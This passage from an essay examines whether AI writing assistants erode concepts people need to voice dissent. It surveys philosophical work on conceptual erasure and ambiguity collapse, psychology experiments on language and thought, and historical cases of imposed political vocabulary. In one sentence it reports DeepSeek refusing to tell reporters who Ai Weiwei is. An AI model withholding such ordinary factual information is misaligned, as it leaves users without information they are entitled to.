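Mollema is mainly concerned with what happens when people outside the West rely on models built in the West, a danger he calls generative hermeneutical erasure. Most training text comes from English speakers and Euro-American cultures, so a model's answers usually use their concepts. The answers read as neutral facts rather than as the product of one tradition among several. As people increasingly use models for tutoring and finding information, they encounter their own community's concepts less often, rely on them less, and eventually can't use them to make sense of their lives. Mollema explains why this would matter using Wittgenstein's comparison of certain beliefs to hinges, which must stay fixed so that people can question and doubt other things. When people lose a concept of this kind, they can no longer ask the questions that depended on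 it.

Mollema's example is the Akan people, many of whom live in Ghana. They have the concepts of *okra*, which gives life to the body; *sunsum*, an activating principle in the person; *mogya*, blood as the source of a person's social nature; and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social and how fatherhood shapes children. He reports that its answers used none of the Akan concepts.

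One objection is that a language model can define more words from minority cultures than any one person could. Mollema replies, rightly, that what matters is which concepts a model uses when nobody asks for them. Falbo's distinction between having a concept and applying it shows why a stored definition may not help. But Mollema's evidence is weak, because his four questions, as printed, are in English and mention neither Ghana nor the Akan, and most English speakers would have answered them much as the model did. A fairer test would ask the questions in Twi, an Akan language, and compare the model's answers with those of Twi speakers.

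Mollema also considers the objection that cultures overlap, since anyone will refuel a car when the gauge reads empty. He agrees that they do, but says that erasure concerns only what cultures do not share, which tends to be rare in the training text. It remains a prediction that a model's answers will lead a community to lose its concepts. Mollema offers no evidence that Ghanaians who use ChatGPT speak less of *sunsum* with their families, who may well have taught them the concept.

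He mentions one case that directly involves dissent, in which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. But the refusal looks like deliberate censorship and has little to do with how rare a concept is in the training text.

Kay and colleagues divide the harms differently. Two of their four categories concern whom people believe. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudiced or false claims from its training text, such as the claim that parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were actors. In manipulative testimonial injustice, people use a model to fabricate such claims. Both can make listeners doubt victims who already have the concepts they need to describe their experience.

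Hermeneutical ignorance is closer to Mollema's topic. It occurs when a model misrepresents a group because it lacks the context to interpret the group's experience. Kay and colleagues cite a blogger's description of images, made with the image generator Midjourney, of a time traveller taking selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and Japanese warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztecs. Developers and raters who share the model's misunderstanding may not notice it. The images are good evidence of what one model produced, but they don't show that any viewer lost a way of understanding Aztecs or smiling.

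Access injustice, the remaining category, occurs when a model gives people worse information because of who they are or which language they use. Kay and colleagues cite researchers who asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants. On average it gave a lower death toll in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish. The answers differed on a fact, but readers of both languages keep the concept of a civilian death. Access to concepts could also become unequal if a model explained function creep to English speakers but not to speakers of a language with little training text. People who needed the concept would then remain in the first position while strangers had it, which is Goetze's separation.

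### Losing useful misunderstandings

Models might also keep new concepts from forming. Ramsoomair's *Pressing Matters* (2025) starts from the philosopher José Medina's idea of epistemic friction, the productive tension between differing viewpoints when they meet. People whose lives don't fit the usual descriptions notice the misfit, and their difficulty making themselves understood can prompt each side to ask what the other means. Ramsoomair fears that models remove this difficulty. A person may ask what an unclear message means, whereas a model tends to give a fluent answer based on the most common interpretation. She imagines email exchanges consisting only of one-click replies, in which nobody stops to correct a misreading.

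Dana's original letter might have led her manager to ask what function creep was, but the smoother letter gives him no reason to. If Ramsoomair is right, models threaten the sixth link, because people have to notice a gap in the shared repertoire before they can repair it.

Ramsoomair considers the objection that the technology is immature and that its mistakes can be useful. When Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, the error drew attention to the neglect of Arabic. She answers that even a model that mastered everyone's individual style would leave people with fewer occasions to talk without it. And when a system misinterprets somebody, it just produces more text, whereas a person might stop to find out what went wrong.

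Friction also does harm, and this argument gives that harm too little weight. Carmita Wood's conversation with the benefits official was full of friction, and the department denied her claim. People who expect listeners to misunderstand them sometimes stop talking, which Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. An assistant that helped Wood explain herself might have done her more good than further misunderstanding. Ramsoomair reports no experiment, so we don't know whether people who communicate through a model ask each other for clarification less often, or how often clarification leads to a new concept.

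### Ambiguity collapse

The change to Dana's "privacy" is a case of ambiguity collapse. Under Gur-Arieh and colleagues' full definition, the model settles on one meaning and bypasses the deliberation and dispute through which people would otherwise choose among the legitimate ones. They use "ambiguity" both for terms with separate meanings, such as "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and for vague terms such as "tall", which has one meaning but no sharp boundary. They exclude words with one clearly correct sense in context, like "bank" in a sentence about a river. They accept that a model often has to settle on one interpretation to be useful, and object only where this causes harm.

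They sort the harms into three levels. At the level of process, people stop doing the work of interpretation and lose the skill and influence that come with it. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. In a manual review, officials who answer to the public would have had to argue about whether the Bible counts. ChatGPT let them skip that argument, which moved power over the phrase's meaning towards the people who design and deploy the model.

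At the level of output, the answer itself misleads. A plain yes or no about the Bible hides that it is a borderline case. The answer may also present a value judgement as a neutral fact, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call normative smuggling. Dana's redrafted letter equates privacy with data security, and she and her manager may not notice that privacy could have been defined differently.

The ecosystem level, where many such answers accumulate, is the one that bears on the shared repertoire. Its main risk is interpretive lock-in. A model's answer assumes one meaning, and somebody reuses that answer in a document, a dataset or a tool. Other people build on it, and eventually reopening the question takes too much effort because habits and routines depend on the settled meaning. For example, social scientists may use a model to label posts as "toxic", and later researchers may treat the labels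 as fact. Or a translator's model may give a deliberately ambiguous phrase one fixed rendering, which later editions copy.

Dana's company could lock in a meaning in the same way. Suppose it uses a model to sort complaints, and the model files only problems with data storage under "privacy". The personnel department copies the category into its forms and training courses. After some years, the forms have no category for a complaint about constant monitoring, and new managers have learned only the narrower sense of the word. An employee who uses "privacy" as Dana did is then in the second position, with a concept her listeners do not understand.

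Each step is plausible, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as "conceptual and diagnostic", and they do not trace any term from a model's answer to a lasting change in how people use it. One of their own examples suggests that a term's meaning can't easily become fixed if it varies with the prompt. In an insurance dispute, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model answered with an unqualified yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

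Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of two outcomes. Models may all give a term the same meaning, which they call monoculture, or they may give it different meanings for different users, who then talk past one another. Each could happen to different terms, but only the first would narrow the shared repertoire. Because the theory allows for either, it is hard to test until somebody specifies which outcome to expect for which terms.

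Another risk at this level is coalition fracture, which matters particularly for protest. Dissenters sometimes need a loose concept to unite them, and a more exact one can weaken them by dividing them. The slogan "We are the 99%" brought together people angry about debt, housing and wages because it left the grievance open. A petition for "privacy at work" could likewise attract both employees who hate having their toilet breaks timed and employees who fear that the company will sell their data. If an AI assistant reworded the petition to specify one of these complaints, the other group might not sign.

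### Courts, schools and style guides

Institutions fixed the meanings of words long before language models existed. Courts define terms, dictionaries list senses, schools correct pupils' speech and newspapers follow style guides. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. First, models are cheap and always available, so people put a wide range of questions to the same system, and any tendency it has takes effect on a large scale. Second, people are perhaps more likely to accept a model's confident prose as final, and to consider or dispute an answer from another person. Third, institutions, unlike models, usually follow recognisable procedures and have identifiable authors and traceable reasoning, so people can appeal against a decision or turn to a rival authority.

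Scale alone does not separate models from schools, since a national curriculum reaches nearly every child, though it covers fewer subjects and does not rewrite private letters. The claim that people take a model's answers as final is empirical, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues hedge it. Plenty of people also treat a dictionary as final. Accountability is the strongest of the three reasons. Dana could appeal against a tribunal's definition of privacy, but she has no way to find out why the assistant added a line about data storage. She can, however, delete that line, which she could not do with a court's ruling.

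Sourati and colleagues say that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, while language models affect expression, perspective and reasoning together. This distinguishes language models from spell-checkers, but barely from schools, which also affect all three.

The long history of standardisation does not show that it is harmless, either. Mollema cites the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who wrote about how colonial rule imposed foreign languages and their distinctions at the expense of inherited concepts. If Wiredu is right, institutions can remove concepts. But colonial powers could force people to use their languages, and a model that offers a suggestion cannot do so unless an employer, school or government makes people use the model.

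### Proposed remedies

Gur-Arieh and colleagues want developers to reward models for recognising that a request has several readings and asking which one the user means. A program could also show interpretations side by side and let the user switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives. They describe Dave Wilner's method for organisations that use models to apply rules. A model judges the same case under several paraphrases of one policy, and if the verdicts differ, people decide the case and reconsider the policy.

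These measures suit the change to "privacy", since the assistant could ask Dana whether she objects to the watching or to the storage of data. They would not bring back "function creep", which was never ambiguous. Showing users what a model changed is more useful for omissions and replacements, and Sourati and colleagues want researchers to test this idea. They also suggest that people might wait to use a model until they have formed their own ideas. Both would help Dana, but a list of changes would not help a colleague who wrote no draft.

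The proposals by Kay and co-authors would help that colleague more. They want training data to include accounts from underrepresented groups, with those groups' consent and involvement, and they want post-training to preserve diverse voices instead of imposing one supposedly neutral voice. They concede that consulting such groups may achieve little if developers are unwilling to understand them. Mollema favours models built for particular countries and languages, such as those in the Netherlands, Chile and Sweden. He also wants societies to protect libraries and human-edited reference works, and people to tell one another when a model leaves out their concepts.

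Ramsoomair doubts that developers can solve the problem through programming, because noticing a misfit takes experience that a model lacks. She recommends teaching people to question what models produce, and points to Tiera Tanksley's work with Black students, who learned to identify racial bias in tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. Such teaching could reach people even if their software never changes. But recognising bias in an answer is easier than noticing the absence of a concept one has never encountered. None of these writers tests whether any remedy keeps a threatened concept in use.

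## Experiments on whether a missing word limits thought

Could Dana's new colleague think of function creep without ever having come across the term? This is partly a question for psychology. The idea that people's language affects how they think is called linguistic relativity, or the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. It has three versions, which need different evidence.

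The strongest claim is that language determines thought, so people cannot think of something they have no word for. George Orwell's fictional language Newspeak rests on this idea, and the strong form of the claim about dissent comes close to it. A milder claim is that language biases thought, so people can draw any distinction but draw some more quickly or more often because their language has words for them. Words may also be tools that people need for some tasks but not others.

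The versions of the claim that language shapes thought predict different results for someone who lacks a word. If language determines thought, she should fail every task that requires the concept it names. If language only biases thought, she should succeed but take longer, or choose differently when there is no right answer. If words are tools for thought, she should fail only the tasks that require using the word, and people who have the word should also fail those tasks when something stops them from using it.

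### Two words for blue

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this makes Russian speakers quicker to tell the two apart. They recruited 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers around Boston and analysed the results of 21 in each group. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which lower square matched it exactly.

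When the lower squares were similar shades, Russian speakers took an average of 1,164 milliseconds if the shades fell on opposite sides of the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*, and 1,288 milliseconds if they fell on the same side. The difference was 124 milliseconds, or about a tenth. For English speakers it was 14 milliseconds, which could be chance. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared in another round, when participants silently rehearsed an eight-digit number while comparing colours, but it remained when they had to remember a pattern of squares instead. This suggests that the Russian words help during the comparison and have not permanently changed anyone's eyesight.

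The English speakers could see the difference, and when they sorted the shades into light and dark blue, they put the boundary almost exactly where the Russian speakers did. They had the concept of light blue but needed two words for it instead of one. The result is consistent with language biasing thought and is evidence against language determining it.

Even this small bias is now in doubt. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes argued in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (2020) that dark shades are harder to tell apart than light ones, and that Winawer and colleagues had averaged results across different shades, with only four trials for each pair. The apparent advantage might therefore come from slow answers on the darkest pairs, especially among the Russian speakers, who were slower overall. Martinovic and co-authors repeated the test at a Scottish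 university with 17 Russian speakers and 18 other people, using 15 of the original 20 shades and 40 trials for each pair. They found no reliable advantage at the boundary.

Those Russian speakers had grown up bilingual, mostly in the Baltic states, which might have weakened the effect. Martinovic and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in Moscow with people who spoke only Russian or had learned English later. These participants were quicker at the boundary between *goluboy* and green, but not at the one between *goluboy* and *siniy*. The method could evidently detect an advantage, but English also separates blue from green, so this result isn't evidence of a difference between languages.

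Other colour findings have weakened. Earlier studies reported that speakers of languages with different basic colour words show different brain responses to colours before paying attention to them. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) attributes those responses to the colours' hue, saturation and brightness, not to categories. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews failed attempts to confirm that colour categories have a stronger effect in the right half of the visual field, which connects to the side of the brain that usually handles language. One attempt tested 230 people in ten versions of the experiment.

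Experiments on colour memory better support the milder version. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which people see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when the two colours fall on opposite sides of the English boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better at the colour boundaries in their own language. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Winawer and colleagues quote, has a modest explanation for results like these. In his account, people remember a colour both as an image and as a word, and using both fallible memories is more reliable than using one.

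Comparisons between languages don't show whether the word or the perception came first. *Seeing blues*, a BioEd Online article about the Russian experiment, quotes a researcher who asks whether Russians have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct, or the other way round.

### Exact numbers without number words

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, appear to have no number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone called the single spool *hói*. When they started with ten and took spools away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so Pirahã seems to lack even a word for "one".

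If language determined thought, people whose language has no words for exact numbers should have no idea of an exact quantity. This seemed to be supported by a 2004 experiment by Peter Gordon, in which Pirahã adults made mistakes even when they only had to lay out as many objects as they could see in front of them. Frank and colleagues later tested 14 adults, most of the adult population of one village, by laying out spools and asking them to put down the same number of balloons.

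When the spools stood in a row in plain view, participants were right in 54 of 56 trials. They were right in only 24 of 56 when the researchers first hid the row behind a folder, and in 12 of 36 when the researchers dropped the spools one by one into an opaque cup. The Pirahã understood that one balloon too many was a mistake, but had trouble remembering an exact number once they could no longer see the spools. Gordon had used batteries on an uneven surface, and Frank and co-authors suspect that the batteries rolled about.

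*Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports a companion experiment in which English speakers who were kept from counting matched quantities much as the Pirahã did. We would expect this if number words are tools. People who have had the words since childhood lose much of the benefit as soon as they can't use them.

According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, Stanislas Dehaene did not believe the Pirahã result, and Elizabeth Spelke suggested that the experiment might be biased. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, argues that language is fundamental to recognising exact quantities above three.

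Evidence from other peoples conflicts too. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study of Indigenous Australian children whose languages lack words for high exact numbers. These children did as well on number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, using spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used. But among the Tsimane', an Amazonian people, how high people could count limited how well they could match quantities. A missing word may do more harm when people have no other method to use.

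Claims that a language lacks certain words also need checking. According to earlier accounts, Awetý, another Amazonian language, had five or ten number terms, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports twenty. Outsiders can easily assume that a term doesn't exist because they don't know it. Berenstain makes a similar complaint about the supposed origin of the concept of sexual harassment.

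The number experiments suggest that a missing word would most plausibly weaken dissent by making incidents harder to remember. A worker's complaint may rest on dozens of small incidents over several months. If a name helps people remember those incidents together, a worker without the name might see each one as wrong but forget how often they happened. This is only an inference from experiments with spools and balloons, though, and the worker could also write down the dates.

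### Names that speed up learning

The people compared in the experiments on colour and number differed in many ways besides whether they had grown up with the words. Labelling experiments avoid this problem by teaching unfamiliar categories and supplying names only in some conditions. In a well-known 2007 experiment by Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, adults learned categories faster and made fewer errors when the categories had names, according to *Categorization in infancy*. *Labels Direct Infants’ Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* adds that the names helped even though participants could have done the task without them.

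Names may work by changing what people attend to. The experiments in *Categorization in infancy* found that infants formed a new category with or without a name, but they attended to what the objects had in common when there was a name and to how the objects differed when there wasn't. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which three-month-olds formed a category when they heard a word but not when they heard a tone, which counts against the explanation that any sound would make the objects more interesting.

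If adults respond to social events in the same way, a name might help an employee see that a joke, a hand on her shoulder and a lost promotion belong together. But the experiments show that people with a name see a pattern faster, not that people without one never see it. They also use objects whose shared features are visible, whereas the employee has to work out what her manager intended.

Names can also make different people's concepts more alike. *Mind Melds* found that people who learned nonsense names for a set of items came to represent the items more similarly than people who had only seen them, even though the participants never communicated with one another. This effect could help dissenters agree on what they are complaining about. It could equally draw a large population towards whichever sense of a word a popular program uses, which may not be the sense a critic needs.

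### Reasoning without language

Xie and Alanwar report that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people think. This is strong evidence that adults do not need words to hold complex thoughts, but weaker evidence about people who never had the words, because people with aphasia usually learned their concepts before they lost their language.

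Deaf people in Nicaragua provide a better test of how language affects learning a concept, in this case a social one. Children at a newly expanded school created a sign language within two generations of pupils, and its early form had less structure than the later one. Adults who had learned only the early form did worse on false-belief tasks, which involve predicting what a person will do when she is mistaken about the facts, typically where she will look for an object that somebody moved while she was out of the room. According to Xie and Alanwar, signers came to understand false beliefs as their vocabulary for mental states grew.

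We can't attribute the result to vocabulary alone, because signers who knew only the early form had a simpler language in every respect and probably had fewer conversations about what people think and feel. Still, the two findings suggest that language helps more with acquiring a concept than with using it. If that holds for political concepts, losing a term such as "function creep" would matter more for people who haven't learned the concept than for those who already understand it.

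### What people miss without a concept

A person may lack a concept whatever language they speak. In *Hypocognition*, Wu and Dunning (2018) review what happens when people have no mental or linguistic representation of a concept. The anthropologist Robert Levy introduced the term "hypocognition" after studying Tahitians who suffered painful losses but had no concept of long-lasting grief, and who said instead that they felt sick or strange. Wu and Dunning say they make no claim about the relation between language and thought, so their review can't show that a missing *word* causes harm.

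Much of the evidence comes from comparing novices with experts. Inexperienced doctors spotted three fewer findings in each lung X-ray than experienced ones. Novice chess players remembered the positions of pieces only a quarter as well as experts. Physics students sorted problems by whether they involved pulleys or ramps, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. People who lack a concept therefore seem to notice less, remember less and explain events more superficially. But experts also have years of practice, and knowing the names of lung diseases isn't enough to read X-rays as well as a radiologist.

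Another example is weaker. A third of people with type 2 diabetes do not know they have it, and Wu and Dunning say these people lack an overarching concept to connect their symptoms. But many of them have surely heard of diabetes and have never been tested for it.

The review also misreports the experiments on colour and number. It says that English speakers were slower and less accurate than Russian speakers at telling blues apart, but the English speakers were faster overall and about equally accurate. It says that the Pirahã could not recall which of two bundles was larger, but Frank and co-authors had asked them to match quantities. Both errors exaggerate the harm done by a missing word.

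The review's most useful evidence for the claim about dissent concerns hypercognition, Wu and Dunning's term for applying familiar concepts too readily. Cardiologists are more likely than infectious disease specialists to diagnose a case as heart disease, and infectious disease specialists are more likely than some other specialists to diagnose an infection. All of these doctors learned about both kinds of illness at medical school. Their diagnoses are an example of crowding out, as Falbo's golden boy was, and support that idea better than two court cases could.

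A single substituted word can have a similar effect. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which people watched a film of a car accident and estimated how fast the cars were going. Those who heard that the cars had "smashed" gave higher estimates, and a week later they remembered broken glass that was not in the film. Replacing "surveillance" with "performance monitoring" in Dana's complaint might likewise change what her manager later remembers of it.

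Missing concepts can also distort a story as it passes from one person to another. In experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, British participants read an Indigenous Canadian legend about a war between ghosts and retold it to others, who retold it in turn. The ghosts soon disappeared from the retellings, and spiritual wounds became physical ones. A complaint built on an unfamiliar concept might likewise turn into a more familiar one by the time it reaches someone who can act on it. But the legend was strange in many ways, so Bartlett's result does not show how much a single missing concept matters.

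A person who lacks a concept may not know that anything is missing. Wu and Dunning call this the totality illusion, because people mistake what they can conceive of for everything there is. But people usually still feel something when they have an experience they lack a concept for. The Tahitians Levy studied felt strange, and Americans enjoy some of the situations that Japanese speakers call *amae*, in which one person indulges another's unreasonable request. Someone who notices that something is wrong has a reason to look for an explanation, as Carmita Wood did.

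### Harassment that people do not call harassment

Colours, chess and X-rays are all far from the experience of being wronged. A more direct test would compare people who call their experience harassment or assault with people who went through something similar but do not call it that. Researchers can ask whether particular acts happened without using either term, then ask separately how each person describes what happened. They can then compare what the two groups did next, such as telling a friend, making a report, leaving a job or blaming themselves.

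Suppose that people who called an incident assault reported it more often. The word might have led them to report it, but there are other explanations. A person may be more likely to call an act assault if it was violent or if the attacker was a stranger, and either fact could also make her more likely to go to the police. Reporting may also come first, since someone who files a complaint learns the official term from the form. A sympathetic friend might both suggest the word and offer to go with her to the police.

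People who avoid a word may still have the concept. A woman can know exactly what rape is and resist applying the word to what her boyfriend did because it would make him a rapist. A definition would not help her much. Her reluctance resembles crowding out more than a conceptual gap, so comparing people who use a word with people who don't can't, on its own, measure the harm of lacking a concept.

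An experiment could avoid some of these problems. An employer with many sites could explain an unfamiliar concept, such as function creep, to staff at half of its sites, chosen at random, and then count complaints about it at every site. If managers behaved the same way everywhere, more complaints at the sites that received the explanation would suggest that the concept made a difference. The researcher would still have to separate the effect of understanding the concept from the effect of learning that the employer was willing to hear complaints about it.

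### From colours and numbers to political concepts

Results about colours and numbers apply only partly to political concepts, which are harder to see in a single instance. Anyone can look at two squares and check whether they match, but whether a wrist scanner is a tool of surveillance depends on its purpose, who agreed to it and who sees the data. A name may help more when people have to connect facts they can't see together. Political concepts are also contested, and managers have a reason to reject an unwelcome one, whereas nobody gains from denying that seven balloons are more than six.

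People can often explain a political concept in ordinary words, whereas a Pirahã speaker has no such substitute for "seventeen". Dana, for example, can say that the company is using the scanners for something nobody agreed to, which conveys most of what "function creep" means.

Pirahã and Berinmo speakers could match quantities and distinguish colours even though they had lived their whole lives without the relevant words. If a language model makes a word less common in emails, that is a far smaller change. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect that it would make an adult unable to think of a criticism she already understands. They are more compatible with her remembering fewer instances of the wrong or taking longer to recognise it.

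People also coin words for things they already grasp. Wu and Dunning mention "shoeburyness", a humorous name for the warmth of a seat that somebody else has just left. Most readers recognise the sensation, though they have never had a word for it. Wu and Dunning suspect that knowing the word will make readers notice the sensation more often, but they also say that nobody has formally tested the related impression that people see a concept everywhere once they have learned it.

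New words can appear quickly when people need them. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes Amazonian languages that traditionally had established words only for "one" and "two". As economic pressure and contact with other groups increased, speakers invented longer expressions for higher numbers and borrowed Spanish number words.

Experiments show that people can develop a shared shorthand within a single conversation. Xie and Alanwar describe one in which pairs had to refer repeatedly to abstract figures. Over several rounds, a description of a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front shrank to "the ice skater". In related experiments with drawings, partners' pictures gradually turned into simple marks that outsiders could not read. This happened only when partners could respond to each other, which suggests that an isolated person would find it harder to develop a shared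 term.

These experiments do not test whether people can act together without a word for the issue. Two partners can settle on a name by talking repeatedly about the same thing, but a thousand employees on different shifts can't, and may need a ready-made phrase to find one another. Carmita Wood's group needed a phrase when it advertised its meeting.

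## Historical cases of imposed political vocabulary

Some governments have promoted one political vocabulary for years and suppressed its rivals. The history of their efforts is a better guide than the Pirahã case to what happens when people lose words they once had, because nobody took number words away from the Pirahã.

### The plan for Newspeak

The most complete plan for removing dissent by removing words comes from a novel. In the appendix to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell describes Newspeak, a reduced English that the ruling Party is designing to make disloyal thoughts "literally unthinkable, at least so far as thought is dependent on words".

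In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party deletes some words and strips others of their political senses. "Free" survives in "this dog is free from lice" but can't mean "politically free". "Equal" comes to mean only equal in size, weight or strength, so "all mans are equal" is grammatical but obviously false. The Party also replaces precise words with blanket ones, such as "crimethink" for everything connected with liberty and equality, so a Party member can tell that an idea is forbidden without being able to say what it is.

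Orwell's Newspeak leaves room for a little dissent. A speaker can say "Big Brother is ungood" but has no words to argue for it, which is close to the weak form of the claim about dissent. The strong form takes longer to achieve. Adults who know ordinary English might remember the old senses of words, so the Party has to wait until people grow up with Newspeak as their only language. It also has to rewrite or destroy earlier literature, which is the main reason it does not expect to finish before about 2050.

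The appendix is fiction, so it isn't evidence that the plan would work. It also doesn't explain why people raised on Newspeak wouldn't coin new terms, as Pano speakers did for numbers. But it shows how much a regime would have to control, including old books and any conversation in which a child might pick up a forbidden meaning of a word.

### Lukes and Scott on whether power reaches thought

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, argues that power can affect what people want and notice as well as what they dare to say. He writes that its most insidious use is "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place" (quoted in *Lukes on power*, 2010). People may then be unaware of their own interests. Anyone could abuse this idea by declaring contented people deceived, so Lukes says that claims about real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute.

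The political scientist James Scott thinks subordinate groups usually see through the official account. *Dans le dos du pouvoir* (Chantraine, 2008) summarises his view that being dominated mostly means swallowing one's resentment in public while resisting behind the backs of the powerful. He calls what these groups say when the powerful can't hear them their "hidden transcript". Scott also counts foot-dragging and false compliance as political acts, although nobody declares them political.

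The Black domestic workers whom Berenstain quotes fit this account, because they had long understood among themselves what their employers were doing. Religion can also preserve a hidden transcript. Enslaved Christians in the American South had to listen to sermons on obedience, but at secret meetings they sang about Moses leading the Israelites out of slavery, a story from the same Bible their owners used.

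If Lukes is right about a particular regime, people would not voice a criticism even to friends they trust, and would have little to say once it was safe to speak. If Scott is right, they would already be voicing it to friends, and it would spread quickly once it was safe. These predictions are hard to test because private talk leaves few records.

### Nazi German

Victor Klemperer, a professor in Dresden and the son of a rabbi, lost his post under the Nazis and survived partly because his wife was not Jewish. He kept notes on the regime's language and published them in 1947. *The Language of the Third Reich* (Klemperer, 2013), an English edition of that book, describes many ordinary words that stayed in use but changed meaning.

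The Nazis used "System" as a contemptuous name for the democratic Weimar Republic, and soon everybody else used it too. In 1935 a carpenter mending Klemperer's gate complained that "in the days of the System" a man could buy a comfortable open collar, whereas now everything was tight and stiff. Klemperer thought the man was mourning lost freedom in a phrase that condemned it. Even if the carpenter meant only collars, he could use the regime's word for the old days and still prefer something about them.

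The verb *aufziehen*, to set up or wind up, is a better example of a word losing its critical sense. When a theatre critic said that an author had "set up" a scene on a grand scale, he meant it was showy and a little dishonest. In June 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, used the verb as plain praise for a Nazi mass organisation, and according to Klemperer the neutral use became normal. That use outlasted the regime. In January 1946, the day after Klemperer finished his note on the word, a member of Dresden's cultural association urged it to "set up" an art exhibition on a grand scale.

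A former judge who worked night shifts with him in 1943 disagreed about the history, remembering that he had heard the verb used neutrally in about 1920. If the judge was right, the Nazis spread a change that had already begun. Germans could still call an exhibition showy, so the change in one verb did not remove the concept.

The word "organise" also came to imply more criticism of the Nazi regime as people repeated it. In 1936 a mechanic who had repaired a car by himself boasted of having "organised" it well, because he had heard about Nazi organisations so often that no simpler verb occurred to him. By the battle of Stalingrad, people were saying that you could not buy good soap and had to "organise" it, and the word now suggested the black market. Klemperer, who caught himself planning to "organise" some tobacco, calls this usage an unconscious criticism of the regime because the speakers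 meant no irony.

Even people with strong reasons to reject Nazi vocabulary used it. The American Interest's *Victor Klemperer and the Decay of Political Language* (2020) reports that residents of the "Jew house" where Klemperer lived described themselves using the regime's categories, and a review in Times Higher Education notes his dismay that even staunch opponents talked like Nazis. Doerr (2002), in *Nazi-Deutsch*, makes the stronger claim that the language helped influence a nation's thinking.

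It is harder to establish that Nazi vocabulary changed people's views. Klemperer's first example of a Nazi word is "punitive expedition". A young man he had treated almost as a foster son used it to describe an attack on communists with rubber truncheons and castor oil. The phrase made a beating sound like official business. But the young man had been defending the Nazis before Hitler took power, so the phrase may have expressed his politics without causing them. Klemperer himself used Nazi words without coming to share Nazi views, though as a scholar of language he was probably less susceptible than most people.

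His alternatives survived in his notes, in conversations during work breaks and in what he had read before 1933. Germans abroad preserved the older language too. In The New School's *Living in Translation*, a refugee who reached the United States in 1939 recalls feeling responsible for keeping German intact. The regime also lasted only twelve years, so almost every adult remembered how people had talked before it.

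An AI writing assistant would reach only some of these channels. It could suggest wording for a typed diary, or summarise an old book so that readers never see the original phrasing. It would have no direct part in two men arguing about a verb beside a tea-mixing drum, although either might use a word he had learned from it.

### Official language under communist rule

After the war Klemperer lived in East Germany. According to Posen Library's *Victor Klemperer*, he joined the Communist Party there but continued to criticise its propaganda in his private notes. Scott would predict this, but the case of one unusually observant man doesn't show how common such private criticism was.

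In the Soviet Union, some of the best-known dissent was public and used the government's own words. *The Terrifying Mimicry of Samizdat* (Oushakine, 2001) describes a demonstration in Moscow on 5 December 1965, the anniversary of the Soviet constitution. About two hundred people gathered with signs that demanded an open trial for two imprisoned writers and read "Respect the Soviet Constitution!" The next year, twenty-five prominent intellectuals wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to oppose attempts to restore Stalin's reputation. They accused Stalin of departing from Leninist norms and warned that honouring him would split the world communist movement. The authorities could find no grounds for calling the letter anti-Soviet, but they still denied some signatories permission to travel and made it harder for others to publish.

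Oushakine argues against Scott that this resistance took place on the surface, in language the dissidents shared with the regime. They may have chosen that language for tactical reasons, or they may have had no other political language in which to appeal to their rulers. The letter alone isn't enough to tell which, since a loyal reformer and a cautious opponent might write the same sentences. In either case, the official vocabulary did not prevent dissent, because it contained ideals to which critics could hold the government, whereas Newspeak was designed to exclude words for such ideals. One Soviet example is *glasnost*, or openness, which dissidents demanded in the 1960s and 1970s, long before Mikhail Gorbachev made it famous as government policy.

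Other people changed what official phrases meant without changing the phrases. In *Interview with Alexei Yurchak*, the anthropologist tells Andres Kurg how AVIA, a Leningrad rock group he managed in the late 1980s, did this. Party slogans called on everybody to work towards the seventieth anniversary of the October Revolution. AVIA named a tour after the revolution's thousandth anniversary and performed with such enthusiasm that the audience found it hilarious. Chto Delat's *You can only effectively parody something* explains that the state could easily identify direct opposition but had trouble recognising exaggerated loyalty as opposition.

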